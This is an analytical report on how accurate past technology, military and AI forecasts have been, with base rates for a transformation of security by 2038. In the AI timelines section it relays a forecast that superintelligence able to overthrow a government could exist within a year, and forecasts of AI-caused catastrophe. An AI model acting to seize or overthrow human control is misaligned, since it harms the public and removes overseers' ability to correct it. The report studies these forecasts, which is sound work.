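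The forecasters judge themselves less harshly for missing attacks through suppliers, which they class as unforeseeable. In the best-known case, SolarWinds, spies hid malicious code in updates that customers trusted. But attackers had already spread the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program's updates in 2017, and the organisers of the New Security Paradigms Workshop were warning about malicious updates in 2018. Ransomware had also made headlines in 2017, when WannaCry disrupted British hospitals. Attackers had already demonstrated both methods, but the forecasters, looking only seven years ahead, did not expect them to be used at scale. A study of inventions would have missed both errors, because neither kind of attack needed a new invention.

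These scenarios had no probabilities attached, and the people who graded them came from the team that wrote them. The retrospective is therefore a useful list of mistakes, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Where trends help

Albright suspected that computing did so well because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to check this. They collected the yearly costs of 53 improving technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and described each by

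*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation *K*, which differs between technologies.

A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes can estimate *μ* and extend it for *τ* years. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

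The *τ* inside the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, repeated every year. This term shrinks as the forecaster collects more data. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate *K* as well. With 33 years of data, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about 2.4 times that of a 5-year forecast.

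Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making over 6,000 forecasts as if from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next, which widens the forecast ranges. The table applies the simpler formula above to their figures for three technologies. The last column divides the error in cost by the yearly trend to convert it into years.

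| Technology | *μ* | *K* | Expected cost after 20 years | Typical range | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1/22,000 of today's | 1/87,000 to 1/5,600 | about 3 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 14% | 6% to 33% | about 9 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 67% | 43% to 105% | about 23 years |

Fye's rule allows a 20-year forecast to be off by 6 years either way. A forecaster of transistor costs would usually pass and a forecaster of aluminium costs would usually fail, even if both used the same method equally well. Transistors are the noisiest of the three, but their trend is steep enough to outweigh the noise. This supports Albright's explanation and suggests that the 80 per cent for computing in 1967 and the 0.87 for military information technology may reflect the subject more than the forecasters' skill.

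The method also compares well with expert judgement, at least in one case that Farmer and Lafond mention. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. Kott argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, published by War on the Rocks, that military planners should also rely on disciplined, quantitative forecasting based on history. He points to a steady rise in the performance of direct-fire weapons over 700 years.

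In security, cost trends are most useful when a control depends on an attack being expensive, as a password does. But no cost trend would have predicted the ransomware rental business, because what was new was who could use the software.

### Why armies expect too much of new weapons

Most weapons have no trend as steady as the transistor's, and the people who know them best often have reasons to be hopeful. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026, Texas National Security Review) collects examples from the United States. Officials and contractors called the electromagnetic rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, revolutionary and game-changing. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. The barrels wore out quickly, and ships couldn't supply enough power. O'Hanlon was more pessimistic about electromagnetic guns,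 which he didn't expect on ground or air platforms by 2020, and his judgment looks better than that of the officials and contractors.

Missile defence shows how such optimism gets into forecasts. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, who was among the best-informed people on the subject, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved". A year later Kahn and Wiener listed cheap missile defence among very likely innovations, and it became one of their four worst predictions. The Army opened a single site in 1975 and shut it within months, because it cost too much and probably wouldn't have stopped a large attack.

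Lin gives several reasons for this. A programme manager who admits to problems may lose the budget to a rival. Officers learn a "can-do" attitude that helps in battle but makes it awkward to say something won't work. People also demand less evidence for news they want to hear than for news they don't.

Even a weapon that works may not give a lasting advantage, because opponents respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several separately targeted warheads on each missile and expected its lead in miniaturisation to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. Forecasters had correctly expected the technology to work, but it did not give America the lasting lead that policymakers expected.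 On a smaller scale, a squad of marines got past a system trained to recognise human movement by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults.

People have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a technology. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not established that they needed it. GPS is now in nearly every American military vehicle and weapon. Lin explains both kinds of mistake by Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law doesn't define where the short run ends, so we can't use it to judge whether twenty years is too long or too short for a particular weapon. Lin's examples also aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often optimists are wrong.

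### From an invention to a transformation

A claim such as "X will transform security by 2038" is much harder to get right than the statements in these studies. Kott and Perconti scored the first of the three levels of change, whether a capability had been shown. None of the studies scored whether old defences had failed. The nearest evidence is an older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy.

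Suppose a new kind of sensor or software has an 87 per cent chance of existing by 2038, based on Kott and Perconti's figure. Suppose also that half of such inventions come into wide use in time, and that one in five of those overturns an existing control. The invention then has just under a 9 per cent chance of transforming security. For a new gun or vehicle, with a 65 per cent chance of existing, the chance is 6.5 per cent. The greater accuracy of forecasts about information technology, the best-supported finding in this literature, changes the result by about two percentage points. Changing the one in five to one in two, which no study rules out, would raise the 9 per cent to 22.

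If a forecaster names 2038 as the most likely year for an event, the event is even less likely to have happened by then. In Mullins's sample, 56 per cent of the predicted events eventually happened, and those were about as likely to come early as late. This suggests that perhaps a third had happened by the year the forecaster named.

These odds apply to one named X. Merrill and Weber's group wrote about quantum computers and digital identities, but criminals changed computer security by renting out software that already existed. So even if every item on a list has low odds, some part of security could still change completely because of something not on the list.

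## How forecasts of AI have fared, and what forecasters expect by 2038

Most people who expect a sharp change in security by 2038 expect AI to cause it, so the odds they give depend on when they think AI will reach a given level of ability. Researchers have been forecasting this since the 1950s. The dates in the best-known early forecasts were far too early, while those in most forecasts since about 2020 have been too late.

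### Early forecasts

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both took almost forty years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon also predicted, in 1965, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

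Chess and logic have fixed rules, and programs got good at them long before they could recognise a face or cross a cluttered room. Simon and Newell generalised from a real success to tasks of a different kind.

Other researchers were more cautious. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of dated predictions, includes six made before 1980, which probably gave systematically earlier dates for human-level AI than later predictions did. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The field's reputation for excessive optimism therefore comes from a few people who made public predictions. AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, understandably, since someone who expects human-level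 AI in 2150 has little reason to announce it.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

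Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts has not held up. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In the cleaned data, people working specifically on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Armstrong and Sotala also seem to have entered Michie's whole survey as a single prediction, which gave the cautious majority of the 1970s very little weight. The popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it also lacks support, since the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

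The clustering is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. Suppose someone believes that, in any year before AI arrives, it has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving. Until it does, the chance of its arrival within the next twenty years is always 50 per cent. Even if that belief is correct, there is a one in eight chance of waiting at least sixty years. Such a forecaster could have said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 and been unlucky rather than foolish. This doesn't excuse Simon's forecast, because he gave a deadline. Pieters's question, asked in 2018 about 2038, has a horizon in the middle of the usual range, so the choice of year is no evidence that anything will happen then.

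### When the errors changed direction

In the largest surveys, AI researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For years their forecasts hardly changed. In 2016 researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2060 from researchers newly contacted in 2019, while those who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076. In the summer of 2022 the median was again 2060.

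OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By October 2023 researchers' median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than it had been about fifteen months before. The organisers also surveyed a broader group, going from 738 people who had published at two conferences to 2,778 from six conferences and journals, which could account for part of the shift.

Another question in the same surveys shows why an exact forecast year should be given little weight. The organisers asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median answer moved from 2164 to 2116. They told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so this question describes nearly the same event as the previous one, although Sarma and colleagues say it also requires economic deployment. Yet the 2023 answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also point out that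 wording can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Survey results also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) starts from the fact that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a curve through each set of three and then combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance by 2038 at 5, 10 and 60 per cent, the average is 25 per cent and the median is 10 per cent, and either could be reported as "what researchers think".

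Forecasters with a proven record did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

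In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on the tournament's first questions to be resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

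The experts' accuracy on other questions is weak evidence that they are right about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Their forecasts for the next few years were unremarkable and similar to those of the less worried group, so scoring short-run forecasts can't do much to show which group is right.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

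In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. According to Todd, what these leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

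| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
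| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, and in 2000 an American foundation offered a million dollars for the answer to each. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, so he shares in the worst miss on the list.

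Todd traces the slow forecasts to two mistakes. First, many forecasters split the difference between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress would last. Second, when a test score rises from 2 to 4 per cent, people tend to expect it to reach 6 next. Steady progress in AI multiplies low scores, so going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20.

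This record is limited evidence, because Todd chose the questions and some of the early forecasts were loose remarks. A few companies' models also produced all of the results, so a single surprise about those models could account for most of the misses. And some forecasters did well over a shorter horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's one-year forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60 per cent and AI scored 72.6.

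The survey's one large error was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Forecasters expected AI to score 62 per cent, but it scored 82. This is only one test in one year, but it is the one most closely related to computer security, and forecasters underestimated AI there too.

Forecasts of AI are often wrong even one year ahead. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is a respectable record for deliberately bold predictions, but a one-third failure rate at one year is a reason to be modest about forecasts twelve years ahead.

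The forecasters who expected the fastest progress now have one of the best records. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI does a year's worth of algorithm research every week by September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of that pace, AI would reach this point after 32 to 41 months, between December 2027 and September 2028. This calculation assumes that the same pace will hold for the later part of the scenario, where progress is much steeper, and nobody can check that yet.

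### What forecasters expect now

The best regular source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

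In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast whether most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance before 2100. If it happens, the experts put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039 and 50 per cent by 2050.

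People often quote 2050 without the "if". Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, so the chance by the end of 2038 is slightly under 20 per cent. (These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians isn't exactly the median of each person's product.) The superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with 2047 as their middle year, so they no longer expect slower progress than the experts do.

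According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an earlier question about the speed of AI progress asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe it as rapid, and the organisers then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with 30 per cent of the panel choosing "rapid", should answer 30, even if they see no chance of a majority choosing it. The organisers corrected the wording but maintained that the main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the chance of a majority.

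Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and earn a score, gives much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates moved from fifty years away to about five years from 2025, even for a version of the question that includes robotics. That version requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test with judges and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable secondary summary, gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2031. A system could meet the question's criteria and still be bad at accounting, which explains some of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP.

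Some individual forecasters have moved further. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 plausible. Patel argues from AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can also be checked, by running the experiment, so Patel expects similarly rapid improvement there, followed by the feedback Good described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how much office work they can take over, and the forecast depends on automated researchers giving models those abilities.

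Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for such an explosion is too weak. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a long-running feedback loop on a fixed supply of chips at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, puts the chance of the explosion at more than 50 per cent, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

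Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the next few years. Erdil argues the cautious side of the debate, yet his 2040 median implies a chance of just under half by the end of 2038, more than twice the LEAP panel's figure for AGI. Over a twelve-year planning horizon, his forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's than to the panel's.

Researchers' forecasts seem to depend partly on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models but also have money and pride invested in the technology, so this difference doesn't show which group is right.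 In a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18 per cent in a scenario where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. Even in that scenario, most of these forecasters expected something to slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

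Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The date in *AI 2040* is a goal the group hopes governments will achieve, not a forecast, so the title doesn't mean that the group has moved its prediction in *AI 2027* by thirteen years.

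### Few of these forecasts are about security

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, tells defence readers that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays one of the most alarming recent forecasts. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates a one in three chance that, unless companies slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate concerns what such a system could do and does not cover whether it would try or whether anyone could stop it.

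*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both give even odds that it comes by 2035, which implies that the experts see about a 31 per cent chance of one by that year. Both groups most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

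The table sorts the forecasts by the level of change they concern.

| Level | Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 (about a third by 2038 on a straight line between them) |
| Capability shown | Metaculus, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | 50% by about 2030 |
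| Capability shown | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Just under 20% by 2038 |
| Capability shown | Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030, no percentage given |
| Capability shown | Erdil, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Capability shown | Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
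| Capability shown | Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, unless companies slow down |
| Use at scale | Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Use at scale | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI changes society at least as much as agriculture did | 35% by 2040 |
| Use at scale | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | About 31% by 2035, 62% by 2050 |
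| Controls overturned | LEAP experts, mid-2026 (nearest available) | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |

The last two rows are poor measures of transformative security change. A catastrophe on the scale of the last row would mean that many controls had failed, but banks could abandon passwords, or navies lose the ability to hide submarines, without anyone dying. A single accident could cause the harm event in the row above and leave every control in use. A forecast of transformative security change needs a probability that defenders will have to replace a named control by 2038, and none of these forecasters gave one.

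### How far past misses should move the dates

Todd's record suggests that people whose forecasts have been too slow should move their dates earlier, but it is harder to say by how much. In August 2025 Todd expected a score of 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI reached 94 per cent after thirteen months, about five times as fast. If LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI shrinks by the same factor, 2050 becomes 2031. The researchers of December 2024 expected to wait 29 years for a Millennium Prize problem and waited less than two, about seventeen times as fast. That factor would bring AGI to late 2027. Because the result depends so much on which miss is used, the correction can only give a direction.

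Forecasters still seem to underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities will advance. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in the spring of 2026, a few months before AI solved a problem of a kind they had given it a 60 per cent chance of solving by 2040. They had already begun to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, the same experts' estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose 0.39. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. AI had nearly reached that level before the survey closed, as METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. A probability of slightly under 20 per cent by 2038 now looks too low, and Erdil's figure of nearly half seems a better starting point.

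The case against applying the correction to security is that a transformation of security is a different and larger event. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster thought a fast pace of AI progress 30 per cent likely and a slow pace 70 per cent likely, and that results like those of 2026 had an 80 per cent chance under the fast pace and a 10 per cent chance under the slow one. After seeing those results, the forecaster should put the fast pace at 77 per cent. If the chance of a transformative security change by 2038 is 30 per cent under the fast pace and 10 per cent under the slow one, the overall chance rises from 16 to 25 per cent. That rise is substantial, but even certainty about the fast pace would take the chance only to 30 per cent. The 30 and 10 per cent figures depend on how defenders, criminals and governments respond, and AI's scores in mathematics are little evidence of that.

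The six misses in Todd's list are closely related, so it would be a mistake to count each one as independent evidence of this strength. A forecaster who did so would become almost certain of the fast pace.

Forecasts were also more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities. Researchers were wrong about mathematics by nearly three decades, while superforecasters were wrong about revenue by about half a year. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by now. Simon and Newell overlooked the same gap between test results and ordinary work when they saw a computer prove theorems and expected computers to master other kinds of thinking soon. The parallel is much weaker than it was even three years ago, because AI in 2026 writes software, handles documents and runs errands online. But the largest recent surprises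 came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar problem about AI systems that make forecasts. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that success decays on other kinds of questions.

The correction is most likely to carry over to computer crime, because attackers can use a new capability without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, a rise of about 27 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecasts are $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031. Losses would therefore grow by about half in the first year, by 27 per cent a year until 2028,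 and by only 12 per cent a year after that, even though AI would then be at its most capable.

The experts may expect defenders to catch up by then. But they may also be repeating the mistake Todd found in the benchmark forecasts, which added a similar amount each year to something that grows exponentially. If losses kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts gave only about a one in four chance of losses at least that high, even with rapid AI progress.

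## How often security has been transformed before

If there is no expert forecast for a specific control, a planner can make a rough estimate for 2038 by counting how often comparable changes have happened and assuming that the rate will stay the same. The estimate can vary severalfold depending on which past changes the planner treats as comparable.

### From a yearly rate to twelve years

If a change has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, the compounding formula from the 25-year forecasts gives the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years:

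*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Twelve years remain between the end of 2026 and the end of 2038. A change that comes once a century on average has an *f* of 1 per cent, which gives a *P* of 11.4 per cent.

Tetlock and colleagues use an invented example to show two common mistakes in working out a long-term chance from a yearly one. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63.4 per cent. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent. Over twelve years, adding gives 12 per cent, close to the correct 11.4, but averaging still gives 1 per cent, which is too low by a factor of eleven.

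The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one year's events don't affect the next year's. Neither assumption is quite true of weapons. An army that has just lost to a new weapon will rush to copy it, and one invention often makes the next easier.

### Ten military revolutions

*Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest by the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, gives an influential list of past military revolutions. He defined a military revolution as a fundamental change in the character of war that occurs when armed forces put new technology into many of their systems and also change how they fight and organise themselves. They often become at least ten times as effective. Technology alone isn't enough. In 1940 the British and French armoured forces roughly matched Germany's in size and quality, but the Germans had worked out how to use tanks,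 aircraft and radios together, and they conquered France in six weeks.

Krepinevich counted "as many as ten" such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

| Revolution | Rough date | What lost much of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 1300s | Charges by heavy cavalry |
| Artillery | 1420s onwards | Castle and city walls |
| Sail and shot | 1490s to 1650 | Galleys with oars |
| Fortress | 1500s | Quick sieges with cannon |
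| Gunpowder | 1550s to 1640s | Longbows and tight squares of pikemen |
| Napoleonic | Around 1800 | Fortresses, which huge armies could surround and pass |
| Land warfare | 1815 to 1865 | Massed attacks in the open |
| Naval | 1840s to 1906 | Wooden sailing warships |
| Interwar (tanks, aircraft, radio) | 1918 to 1940 | Slow-moving armies, and battleships as the centre of a fleet |
| Nuclear | 1945 onwards | Protecting a country by winning the war |

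Ten revolutions in about 700 years is one every 70 years, or 1.4 per cent a year, which gives a 16 per cent chance of another by the end of 2038. Five of the ten have come since 1800, if the Napoleonic one counts. Five in 226 years gives a 24 per cent chance, and four, without the Napoleonic one, gives 19 per cent. In 1994 Krepinevich thought an eleventh, built on sensors and precision weapons, was in its early stages. He didn't accept the 1991 Gulf War as proof that it had arrived, because the Americans hadn't changed their doctrine or organisation much. They had also dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in their 1972 air campaigns over Southeast Asia as they did in the Gulf. Counting the eleventh would make six since 1800 and raise the chance to 28 per cent.

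Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Five revolutions since 1800 would be plausible if the true rate were anywhere from one every 115 years to one every 22 years. Those rates imply a chance of about 10 to 43 per cent of another revolution by 2038.

Not all ten revolutions transformed security. The fortress revolution, for instance, restored an old protection. Engineers replaced tall castle walls with low, thick ones that cannon couldn't easily break, and sieges went back to taking months or years. A strict count might keep only the four cases in which a country's main protection stopped working: the artillery, Napoleonic, interwar and nuclear revolutions. Four in 700 years gives about a 7 per cent chance of another by 2038.

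Historians also disagree about how big a change has to be to count. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* explains a distinction that MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray drew in 2001. They use "military revolution" only for changes that remake states and societies as well as armies, and call changes within the military sphere "revolutions in military affairs". Murray counts five military revolutions since the seventeenth century, or about one every 75 years. That rate implies a 15 per cent chance of another by 2038, almost the same as the figure from Krepinevich's full list, although the two men were counting different things.

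These calculations treat a revolution as if it happened in a single year. According to Krepinevich, navies took roughly half a century to get from wood and sail to the steel battleship, and the nuclear revolution took about fifteen years. He says the change is gradual, but at some point armies have to accept that their old measures of strength no longer apply. If revolutions start once every 45 years and last thirty, at least one is under way about half the time. So the probability that a military revolution will be under way in 2038 should be much higher than the probability that a new one will start by then.

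### Jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected data on 38 technology trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

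*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. They include an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge, two telegraph cables, a superconductor and three weapons. On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives any one trend a 1.2 per cent chance of a jump by the end of 2038. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so the chance for an ordinary trend is probably lower.

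However, security depends on many trends at once. If it depended on ten independent trends, the chance of a large jump in at least one would be 11 per cent, and with a hundred it would be 70 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that some trend will jump while giving each one very low odds.

Most jumps don't change security. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when an earlier German gun had reached only about one mile, and hit Paris from 75 miles away. It frightened people, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, it could hit nothing smaller than a city, and it was soon gone. The atomic bomb of 1945, by contrast, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight, after explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. But that jump was in power per kilogram, and Grace found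 no clear sign that nuclear explosives were cheaper for the same effect.

The third weapon, the intercontinental missile, cut the time to deliver a warhead between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes in 1957. This jump was predictable because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to leave the atmosphere at several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and anyone who followed both trends could have worked out that the first rocket with enough range would also be far faster than any bomber. Steady progress in one measure can produce a discontinuity in another.

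Economists use a different unit, the general-purpose technology, which nearly every industry can adopt. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. At a rate of three in the 250 years since James Watt's engine of 1776, the chance of another within twelve years is 13 per cent, or 18 per cent if AI counts as a fourth. These technologies changed security a great deal, but often decades after their invention.

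### Great wars

In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimates that very big wars, like the two world wars, have happened once or twice a century on average. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2038 is 11 to 22 per cent.

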